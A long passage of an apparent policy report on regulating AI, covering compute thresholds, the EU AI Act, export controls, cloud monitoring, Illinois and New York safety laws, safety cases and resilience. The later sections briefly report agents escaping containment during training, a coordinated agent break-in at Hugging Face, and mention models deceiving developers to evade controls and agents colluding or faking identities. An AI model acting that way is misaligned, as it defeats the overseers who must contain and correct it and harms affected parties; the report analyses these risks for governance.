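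Estimates of the computing power required vary even more. One commenter estimated that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, which would cost about $200,000 to match in 2025 and perhaps $30,000 five years later. That is 15 times the figure implied by Byrnes's comparison with 2022, but many small groups could still afford it. Another estimate is that a single emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which only large companies and states could afford. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because the estimate is for running an emulation rather than training a new system, and an emulation has to reproduce biological detail that brain-like AI might not need.

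### If brain-like AI needs large data centres

If brain-like AI needs a lot of compute, several of Byrnes's conclusions no longer hold. Only a handful of companies and states could build it, rather than tens of thousands of groups, and officials could find them through their chips and electricity use. Researchers could still publish small experiments, but few people could turn them into something dangerous. Developers would also need a lot of money, so they would have more reason to show investors results and sell early versions. Outsiders would then have a better chance of seeing what was coming.

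A company with a million chips would still have to set the system's goals by writing a reward function, and nobody knows how to write a safe one. The system would still learn continually, so test results would still go out of date. Progress might be slower if each experiment took months on a large cluster. But Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends mainly on the algorithm being simple, and simple algorithms can need a lot of computing power.

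There could also be less warning time than the size of the machines suggests. A company that already had a large data centre for language models could switch it to a brain-like algorithm without building anything new. Inspectors who counted chips and measured electricity might see no change, so they would need to know what the company was training.

The benefit of testing before release could depend heavily on how much compute brain-like AI needs, as the rough formula illustrates with invented values. Suppose continual learning reduces the chance of detection to 40 per cent in both brain-like scenarios. If brain-like AI needs a lot of compute, the testing duty might cover 90 per cent of dangerous systems, and officials might act in time on 80 per cent of findings. The duty would then avoid 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29 per cent, of the harm. If brain-like AI needs little compute, coverage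 might fall to 20 per cent and timely action to 40 per cent, and the duty would avoid only about 3 per cent.

Greenblatt expects early versions of brain-like AI to be inefficient and later ones to need much less computing power. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, a system that first needed 10,000 chips would need ten after three years. At that rate, data-centre oversight would work at first but gradually become ineffective, giving a government about three years to learn from the first developers and prepare for others to build it.

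## Testing rules tied to computing power

Governments can use computing power to regulate AI in three main ways. They can apply legal requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of it, restrict who may buy the chips, or require data centres and cloud companies to report their capacity and customers. The compute rule in the running example uses a threshold, but a real government might use all three. Each approach depends on the assumption that dangerous AI needs far more computing power than ordinary businesses and researchers use.

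### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

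The presumption can be wrong in either direction. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model is above the compute threshold can contest it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 per cent of full speed reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. The other starts from the model's design. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under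 the 10²⁵ threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

The threshold dates from 2023, and many people want to change it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher one to spare their companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models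 were about to exceed the threshold. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July didn't change it.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August.

### Why regulators start with computing power

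To rank models by danger, a regulator would have to test them all, which takes skilled people and can't begin until the models exist. By contrast, developers can estimate a model's training compute before training it, and officials can verify the figure afterwards, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Using as much compute as the leading models also costs millions of dollars, so a threshold can exempt universities, small companies and individual researchers.

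They recommend using a compute threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, and updating it regularly. The threshold doesn't measure danger. The European Commission likewise calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Even as a filter, compute doesn't let regulators predict at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. When OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since an attack on a power grid, for example, either works or doesn't.

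*Beyond Compute* (Watson, 2025) proposes replacing the single number with a weighted score of 13 factors. Training compute gets 7 per cent of the weight, while autonomy and unexpected abilities get 11 per cent each. This score could cover more kinds of danger, but at least 38 per cent of it depends on how the finished model behaves, so nobody could calculate it before training. Watson also doesn't derive the weights from evidence, so a company just above the cut-off would have good grounds to dispute them. The score would be more useful for examining models that a compute threshold had already picked out.

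A compute threshold misses specialised systems. Watson notes that biological design tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, need far less compute than advanced language models. For such cases, Caputo suggests also requiring anyone who trains a model on certain sensitive data to report it. That rule would work however little compute the model needed, but only if someone controlled access to the data.

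### Caputo's objections to the EU rule

Caputo wrote in January 2025, before the Commission published its guidelines. One of his objections is that the Act's threshold applies to models, while much of the new risk comes from systems that people build around them. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, which add nothing to the model's training compute. Goemans and colleagues describe Big Sleep as the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Other teams have since built similar tools.

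The EU has partly addressed this problem. The AI Office also oversees systems built by the company that made the underlying model, according to Mondaq. If a different company builds the system, national authorities are usually responsible, and they may know much less about the model inside it.

Caputo also doubted that "cumulative" training compute could cover the work behind reasoning models unless officials stretched the phrase. Officials have since defined it broadly in the guidelines. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that it includes compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as pretraining. If a developer distils a large model into a small one, the small model's total includes the compute used for the large one. The attempts a model makes during RL would probably count too, because they determine how its parameters change.

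Rules tied to computing power can still miss important changes to existing models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments. But Ord estimated that reinforcement learning made up only about 1 per cent of the training compute for OpenAI's o1. If a separate company had turned the base model into a reasoning model, it would have fallen far below the threshold and avoided a provider's duties.

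Pistillo and colleagues quote the Act as counting work intended to improve a model "prior to deployment". That phrase is hard to apply to a system that learns continually and may do most of its learning after release.

Caputo's third objection is that the rule relies on officials already knowing which companies matter. The Commission can designate any sufficiently capable model, whatever its training compute, but someone has to decide which models to examine. Caputo expected officials to watch a few leading companies and use the threshold as the real cut-off. The AI Office's first requests fit this expectation, since its questions about safety and security reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. This shows it can deal with dozens of known developers on a simple duty,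 but not that it could find hundreds of unknown ones.

### How fast the threshold goes out of date

Developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls by a factor of *r*ⁿ in *n* years. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP is a hundredfold drop, so the time it takes is:

*n* = log 100 / log *r*

If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP will need 10²³ FLOP after about 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same drop takes about 2.6 years.

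Published estimates of *r* vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Pistillo and colleagues cite nine months.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Basis | Time from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Halving every 14 months | 7.8 years |
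| 2.5 times | Halving every 9 months | 5 years |
| 3 times | Slightly faster than halving every 8 months | 4.2 years |
| 5.3 times | Halving every 5 months | 2.8 years |
| 6 times | Slightly faster than the top of the range | 2.6 years |

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. The computing power needed for the abilities that worry regulators may fall at a different rate from that needed for text prediction. Methods have also changed since 2024.

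A threshold can still be useful while the computing power needed to reach a dangerous ability falls. If the first developers to reach that ability use the most compute, officials can examine their models and prepare defences before smaller groups catch up. In these examples, the requirement takes between 2.6 and 7.8 years to fall a hundredfold. The benefit depends on whether officials recognise the danger in the first models and use the time well.

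Falling compute requirements also complicate the debate over where to set the threshold. France and Germany want it higher because ordinary commercial models now pass it. That makes sense if the purpose is to identify the world's few most capable models, because the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to Pistillo and colleagues. But if the purpose is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall. If two thresholds started at 10²⁵, and one rose fourfold a year while the other fell threefold, they would differ by a factor of about 1,700 after three years, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

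A brain-like system could start below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. One commenter on Byrnes's essay put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of that threshold. This is still above 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rough guide for what counts as a general-purpose model. A system trained with that much compute might therefore have to meet the basic documentation duties but not the stricter ones for systemic risk.

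The EU could lower its threshold to 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations, but 100 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could reach that in 87 days. The strict duties would then apply to many universities and small companies, and the threshold would lose one of its main advantages. Even the lower threshold would be too high if Byrnes is right that brain-like AI will need still less compute.

### What more computing power at run time changes

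Compute used to run a finished model doesn't count toward the EU threshold, although it can greatly improve results. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A model below a training threshold may therefore match one above it if its user runs it for longer.

Many of the most impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the underlying model still matters a great deal. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but argue that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results with them. A training-compute threshold would still cover the models with the highest potential, but it would miss a growing number of weaker models that are still dangerous.

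Caputo considers counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. A total across all users would be a poor measure of danger, because a popular model can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute answering customers than it used in training, even if they only ask for recipes. Regulators would need to know how much compute one customer was using on one problem, and only the company running the machines could tell them.

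### Chip export controls

Export controls limit who can obtain the chips needed to train and run advanced AI. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-design tools to Chinese companies in 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a wider scheme, which Caputo describes. Close allies could buy freely. Most other countries could import up to 50,000 advanced chips a year, or more if the buyers met security requirements. A third group, including China, could buy effectively none. The US Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would withdraw the scheme, but it is still a useful example of what export controls can do.

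A country with 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could train a model at the EU threshold in about six days, so the cap would not have stopped most countries from training powerful models. It would have limited how many they could train, how much larger they could make them, and how many copies they could run.

Export controls depend on three assumptions: advanced AI needs specialised chips, buyers can't get enough of them through smugglers or by renting machines abroad, and better methods won't quickly make up for the shortage. Suppose controls leave a country with a tenth of the compute that the leading developer uses, but its researchers learn about new methods as soon as everyone else. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the country reaches the leader's present ability after about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold a year, that takes about 1.3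 years, though the leader will probably have moved further ahead by then.

Methods can spread quickly. DeepSeek answered o1 with R1 within months. As Watson points out, scarcity may also give developers a stronger reason to find efficient methods, which would shorten the delay. Caputo adds that if better algorithms or data replaced scale as the main source of progress, demand for chips could fall and countries could obtain them more easily. The controls would then achieve little while annoying friendly governments.

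The growth of RL and inference has so far given chips more uses. A country with few chips can train fewer models, do fewer experiments and run fewer agents. This makes export controls more valuable in the RL-heavy scenario than if chips mattered only for pretraining. But export controls can only delay development abroad. A government that uses them still needs another way to deal with dangerous systems that its own companies build.

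### Reports from data centres

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models. It set a separate threshold for data centres with a theoretical capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

These two thresholds didn't match well. A data centre with half that capacity would have been exempt, but it could have trained a model at the 10²⁶ threshold in 58 days while running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. The developer would still have had to report the model, but officials would have had no data-centre report to check the developer's claim against. A developer can also spread training across several sites, and Watson warns that distributed methods could make large training projects much harder to monitor.

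Officials can use data-centre reports to find out where large numbers of chips are and who owns them. The reports contain little about what the chips are doing, so inspectors would still need a company's code or training records to tell RL training from serving customers, or language models from brain-like AI.

### What cloud companies could monitor

Cloud companies rent out computing power, so they can observe some of the use that a training threshold does not cover. Goemans and colleagues discuss three possible methods.

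The simplest measure is for cloud companies to check customers' identities, as banks do. This could help officials trace an attack, but critics say such checks would conflict with privacy rules. A cloud company could also scan for dangerous content and keep the records only when an automated system found strong signs of misuse, such as work on developing a pathogen. Scanning is easier when the cloud company runs the AI model. If customers rent bare machines and run their own software, the company may need new privacy-preserving technology to inspect their work.

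The third method is to look for unusual patterns of computing. Caputo proposes that cloud companies report a customer whose compute for running a model exceeds the compute used to train it by a set amount, unless the customer is trusted or authorised. But misuse may need much less compute than that. Suppose a criminal uses a 100-billion-parameter model to make 10,000 attempts at a hacking task, each a million tokens long. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the attack uses 1/4,500 of the training compute. A hundred H100s at 40 per cent of full speed could finish it in about 14 hours, and many legitimate customers run larger jobs.

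Combining the methods would produce fewer false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, of whom 100 are misusing AI. A content scanner that catches 90 per cent of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would produce 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose the company investigated only flagged customers whose computing also spiked, and that spikes occurred among half of the flagged misusers and 1 per cent of the other flagged customers. It would then have 45 correct alerts and about ten false ones, but would miss more than half of the misusers.

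In these invented figures, spikes and false content alerts are unrelated among innocent customers. In reality, a security firm testing its clients' networks might trigger both. Goemans and colleagues would therefore also check whether the activity fits a verified customer's legitimate purposes. They caution that nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is commercially, technically and legally feasible.

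Even a very good system would cover only cloud computing. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines has no cloud provider to notice them, and a large developer with its own data centre might not have one either. Content monitoring would also give a dishonest official more records to misuse, so in the running example, a package that included it would score worse on freedom from abuse of power than one that only required data centres to report their size.

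### How the levers fare in the four scenarios

The two brain-like scenarios share a learning method, so comparing them isolates the effect of computing power. If brain-like AI needs very large data centres, officials can still find its developers, and export controls can still slow its spread. If it runs on a few ordinary machines, all three levers fail. They would also fail for a language model that needed very little compute, even if it never changed after release and reasoned in plain English.

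So these levers fail for systems that need little computing power, whether or not they are brain-like. A brain-like design causes problems later, when testers examine a system flagged by the threshold and find that it keeps changing. Unusual hardware could be an exception, because operations on living neurons or light-based chips, which Watson considers possible for future AI, might be as hard to count as those on neuromorphic chips.

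The verdicts below cover only whether each lever finds or slows the developers it targets, not how well officials would then test the systems.

| Lever | Scaled language models | RL-heavy agents | Low-compute brain-like AI | High-compute brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | **Works.** Leading developers pass the line and can say so before training, but the number needs regular updates. | **Partly works.** It covers the leading developers but misses gains from inference, tools and small amounts of added RL. | **Fails.** Systems fall below any line that spares ordinary research, and officials can't designate a model they don't know about. | **Works at first.** Developers pass the line, but later versions may need less compute, and learning after release may not count. |
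| Chip export controls | **Partly work.** They delay developers abroad, by less time if methods improve quickly. | **Partly work.** The delay may be longer because developers need chips for RL and inference too. | **Fail.** Almost every country already has enough machines. | **Partly work.** They delay developers abroad until the compute needed falls. |
| Data-centre and cloud monitoring | **Works for training.** Large runs need large sites, though misuse of finished models is harder to spot. | **Partly works.** Officials can find the sites but struggle to tell training from use, and attacks may look like ordinary work. | **Fails.** Developers don't need a large data centre or a cloud account. | **Partly works.** Officials can find the sites but need to inspect code or records to learn what kind of AI is there. |

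## Testing rules tied to companies, training practice and public preparedness

Rules based on computing power miss dangerous systems that need little of it. Governments can also regulate the companies that build AI, set conditions on how they train it, hold people responsible for the harm it causes, and prepare the public to withstand that harm. These measures don't have to depend on a compute threshold, although the best-known company rules include one.

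### Abilities that don't come from a better model

Tests of individual models work best when training determines what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. Three kinds exist now: inference gain (from running the model longer), systems gain (from better tools, instructions or teams of agents) and asset gain (from secret data or other resources the developer never had). In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used systems gain by building an elaborate spying system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Asset gain could be large, because in some research specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute.

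Three other kinds may matter more in future: embodiment, continual learning and diffusion. Embodiment means putting a model in a robot, where a mistake could injure someone. Diffusion covers the combined effects of many systems in wide use. If most banks relied on one model, for example, they would all share its flaws, and one bank's failure could set off others.

Goemans and colleagues identify which of nine governance approaches look useful for each kind of gain. The table lists the pairings of approach and gain that they explain most fully.

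| Kind of gain | Approaches they consider useful |
|---|---|
| Inference | Forecasting, rules on companies, cloud monitoring |
| Systems | Rules on companies, on the firms that build products around a model, and on agents |
| Assets | Monitoring after release, testing with national security agencies, controls on physical supplies |
| Embodiment | Cooperation between model developers and robot makers |
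| Continual learning | Monitoring after release |
| Diffusion | Rules on companies and on agents, societal resilience |

These pairings are the researchers' judgement. Nobody has measured how much risk each approach removes, and Goemans and colleagues claim only "preliminary usefulness" for them. Their advice is thinnest on continual learning, which matters most in both brain-like scenarios. They suggest monitoring, but add that much will depend on how developers make continual learning work.

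Goemans and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the base model still limits what users can achieve. They reply that the other approaches should add to model testing, not replace it. Critics could also say that the alternatives are premature, and that pursuing them all would spread officials too thinly and leave a patchwork of rules. They reply that governments will be unprepared if they wait until model testing has clearly failed. That is a good reason to start work on the alternatives, but it doesn't settle how many people a government with 50 technical staff should move from model testing to other work.

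### What the Illinois and New York laws cover

Entity-based regulation covers a company because of its size or spending, and regulators examine how the company manages risk across everything it builds. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper. Officials might require a company to have a safety team with real authority, or to review any model again before letting it reason for much longer. These duties would still apply if the company changed its training method or used a new model only internally.

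The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, places its main duties on a "large frontier developer". To qualify, a company must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, and must have trained or begun to train a "frontier model", defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two tests. An earlier version also required the model to have cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. News reports often describe the two laws as company rules, which makes them sound broader than they are. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, for instance, defines the companies covered as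 those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers will have to register, publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models. In Illinois, they must register from the same date, but they don't have to publish a framework or pay for a yearly independent audit until January 2028. In both states the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just passes the revenue test, the larger fine is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue.

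The compute test gives these laws much the same weakness as the EU's threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Byrnes's guess for brain-like AI implies about 2 × 10²² operations, one five-thousandth of these states' threshold. Even a company that already reports on its language models would not have to report on such a system to either state.

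Another condition could exclude brain-like AI even if it needs a lot of compute. A frontier model has to be a "foundation model", which both laws define partly as a model "trained on a broad data set". That describes language models well, but a system that learned from its own experience, as Ineffable Intelligence plans for its superlearner, might not qualify. A prosecutor could argue that a stream of experience is a data set, but the company could reasonably argue that it isn't.

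The table compares the main duties in the two state laws with a rule that applied to anyone who passed either test.

| Developer | Covered by the Illinois and New York laws? | Covered if either test is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI company with a very large language model | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with $1 billion from investors, no sales and a very large language model | Only by basic duties, such as reporting incidents | Yes |
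| Large company with a brain-like system trained on ten chips | No | Yes |
| Small group with the same brain-like system | No | No |
| Supermarket chain with a small program that predicts sales | No | Yes |

A legislature might require both tests because revenue alone would bring in thousands of companies that, like the supermarket, do nothing dangerous. The company rule in the running example has no compute test, but it avoids most of this problem by counting spending on AI research instead of revenue. It would cover the start-up and could cover the large company's brain-like system. A bank with a big AI research department might still have to comply for no good reason.

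### Where company rules fail

No trigger based on size can reach the small group. How much this matters depends on who builds the dangerous systems. In the low-compute scenario, testers detected the danger 40 per cent of the time, and officials acted in time on 40 per cent of the testers' findings. If large companies built half of the dangerous systems, the company rule would avoid 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, of the harm. If they built a tenth, it would avoid 1.6 per cent. Large companies might well build the first brain-like systems, since they employ many of the best researchers. Most of the rule's benefit would then come early, before the method spread.

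Rules tied to companies also become much less effective when a developer publishes a model's weights. Officials can influence the decision to publish, but afterwards the company can't supervise the people who download the model or recall their copies. Goemans and colleagues add that licences for developers could protect established companies from competition, and that internal rules can turn into box-ticking.

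SB 315 could encourage box-ticking. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine a large developer for not following it. A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise promising as little as the law allows. A short meeting, for example, would satisfy a promise to "review test results before release". Publication gives some protection, because outsiders can compare companies' promises. In New York, a new research centre at Binghamton University will also help the state review the frameworks.

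### Auditors and employees

The audits in SB 315 have the same limitation. Auditors must assess whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, and must examine its internal controls, but they don't have to decide whether its models are safe. The law does address some common auditing problems. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor's payment can't depend on the result, and the auditor must have access to unredacted documents.

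Lawmakers and industry disagreed about whether anyone could do this work. The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards existed (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Daniel Didech, the bill's Illinois House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms already had the ability. He may be right about checking whether a company kept its promises, which resembles ordinary auditing. Judging a brain-like system's reward function would be far harder because nobody yet knows what a safe one looks like.

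Experts disagree about audits too. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey of 24 American experts, conducted for RAND in January and February 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and can reconsider its answers. The panel rated the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures.

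| Panel's judgement | Measures |
|---|---|
| Most promising | Incentives to find and disclose risks; voluntary safety standards |
| Uncertain | Most of the 11 categories |
| Least promising | Mandatory audits; mandatory safety standards; government restrictions on who may develop or use AI |

The experts became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on, and they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. By contrast, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) found strong support for outside audits before release. Along with incident reporting and risk assessment before release, these audits were one of three measures, out of 27, that more than 60 per cent of its experts endorsed in all four areas of risk.

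The earlier survey asked whether a measure would reduce risk and was technically possible, while RAND's panel could also mark down a good measure because governments were unlikely to adopt it or would implement it badly. Since then, the Illinois House has passed mandatory audits by 110 votes to 0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a state could adopt them. The vote doesn't show whether audits will work, and the first ones are more than a year away. The sample of 24 people was also small, and they answered when reasoning models were only a few months old.

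Employees can notice things that auditors miss, such as a research team that has quietly switched to a new learning method. SB 315 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. But the whistleblower section protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a problem in another team would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In the low-compute scenario, a group of 15 people might have no safety staff, and its members would probably share the beliefs that led them to start the project.

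### Conditions on training runs

Rules that take effect at release don't cover a system that escapes during training, as an OpenAI agent did in September 2026. A government could instead require a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) recommends that leading developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk work document safety cases. It suggests lighter duties for smaller users.

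For a large RL run, the procedure might work like this:

1. Before the run, the developer lists what the model could do wrong, such as breaking into outside computers.
2. For each item, it presents evidence that the model lacks the ability or that the barriers around it will hold.
3. A reviewer who doesn't work on the project tries to find mistakes in the argument.
4. The run pauses at agreed points, and continues only if the argument still holds.

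OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. A safety case for that test could not have claimed that the agents were unable to hack, so it would have had to rely on the barriers containing them. A reviewer would have had a clear reason to test those barriers first, but might still have missed the gap in them. The value of a safety case depends on how well reviewers look for its flaws, and a company under commercial pressure may prefer reviewers who don't try very hard. The Illinois and New York laws require developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use, but they don't require anyone to approve a training run.

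Safety cases suit continual learning better than release tests do, because they don't assume that training ends. A developer would have to keep defending its safety argument for as long as the system learned. Choosing how often to review that argument is difficult. If reviews took place every ten days and a dangerous ability was equally likely to appear at any time between them, the system would have the ability for an average of five days before the next review. Daily reviews would cut this to half a day, but if each one took the training run offline for six hours, the run would lose a quarter of its time, and developers would have a strong reason to rush the reviews.

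Brain-like AI would make the second step much harder. A developer could show a reviewer its reward function, but neither would know what evidence was enough to show that the system's goals were safe. An honest reviewer might have to stop every run. Stopping every run would be safe in the high-compute scenario if other countries did the same, but in the low-compute scenario, small groups could train without telling a reviewer.

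### Incident reports, liability and oversight of agents

Incident reports can alert officials to dangers that nobody thought to test for. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. Members of the public can file reports too, and a public report could be the first sign of an unknown developer. However, a hospital under attack might not know what kind of AI was involved.

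The definitions leave out many near misses. In Illinois and New York, a stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified. A government that wanted to learn about new kinds of AI early would need a wider definition, with some protection for companies that reported minor failures. Such protection fits the RAND panel's preference for rewarding disclosure. Romanosky and colleagues also suggest legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws.

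Liability requires whoever causes harm to pay for it. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* includes courts among six tools for aligning innovation with public safety. Courts don't need to know in advance how developers will build AI, so liability can adapt to a new paradigm without a new statute. SB 315 and RAISE don't give private citizens a new right to sue, but they leave existing legal duties in place.

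Liability works best when the developer can pay for the damage. A group with $5 million loses the same amount whether its system does $5 million of harm or $5 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Compulsory insurance could help, but only if the group obeyed the law and an insurer could estimate the risk. Victims may also struggle to prove who was at fault when one company trained the model, another gave it tools and a third deployed it.

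Rules on agents apply when AI systems act for people. Goemans and colleagues suggest limits on what an agent may access, identification numbers that link it to whoever is responsible, and standard ways for agents to communicate. They also want groups of agents to be tested together, because agents can collude or interfere with each other even if each is harmless alone. Testing a single agent would miss the kind of coordination seen among hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face attack.

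A criminal wouldn't give an agent an honest identification number, but banks, cloud companies and government websites could refuse to deal with any agent without one, however it learned and however little compute it used. An agent could get around the check by pretending to be a person or stealing another agent's number, so the check would only make crime slower and more expensive. Requiring numbers could also make ordinary life less private if officials could look up everything people's agents did for them.

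### Preparing the public

Societal resilience doesn't require officials to find the developer. Someone who uses AI to design a dangerous virus still has to make it, and may order the DNA from a commercial supplier. The supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Goemans and colleagues report that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen properly. Someone without federal funding could still look for a supplier that doesn't.

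*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how senior officials coped when they couldn't control an AI developer. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed the exercises for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded. The officials could put pressure on its developer, but that meant acting against a company they had promoted as a national champion.

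In the second turn, a rival published the weights of an equally capable model with few safety limits, so officials could no longer solve the problem by pressuring FlowGPT's developer. Participants found that they lacked basic preparations. They had not agreed when a series of attacks would count as a national crisis, and spent time debating it. They didn't know which hospitals, power companies and government systems were most exposed. The government couldn't evaluate the developer's model, so they had to rely on the developer's account of it.

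The exercises show how an open-weight language model can make a policy that depends on one company fail, even though the kind of AI hasn't changed. They can't show that resilience works, because the organisers decided what happened and nobody tested the defences.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) bases its case for resilience on more ordinary failures. Jackson, a RAND researcher, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Jackson expects similar accidents as companies connect AI agents to power grids, supply chains and one another. He argues that a country that recovers well from them could overtake one that developed advanced AI first.

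Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries, and the first gets it three years earlier. If the first loses 40 a year to accidents and the second loses 30, the first is ahead by 180 when the second begins. The second then gains on the first by 10 a year and catches up after 18 years. If the first loses 70 a year instead, its lead is only 90 and disappears in a little over two years. Jackson thinks even modest advantages in resilience could be enough to overcome a later start, but in this example a modest advantage takes 18 years to do so.

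One main weakness of resilience is that defenders have to know roughly how harm might occur. DNA screening helps against an engineered virus but not against an AI system that manipulates financial markets. A system much more capable than its opponents might also find a way to cause harm that nobody had considered, which is the danger Byrnes worries about most.

Defences can be too slow as well. If an AI system finds a flaw in hospital software on Monday and exploits it on Tuesday, a hospital that installs updates once a month will probably get the fix too late. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but somebody still has to test each repair and install it without shutting down an operating theatre.

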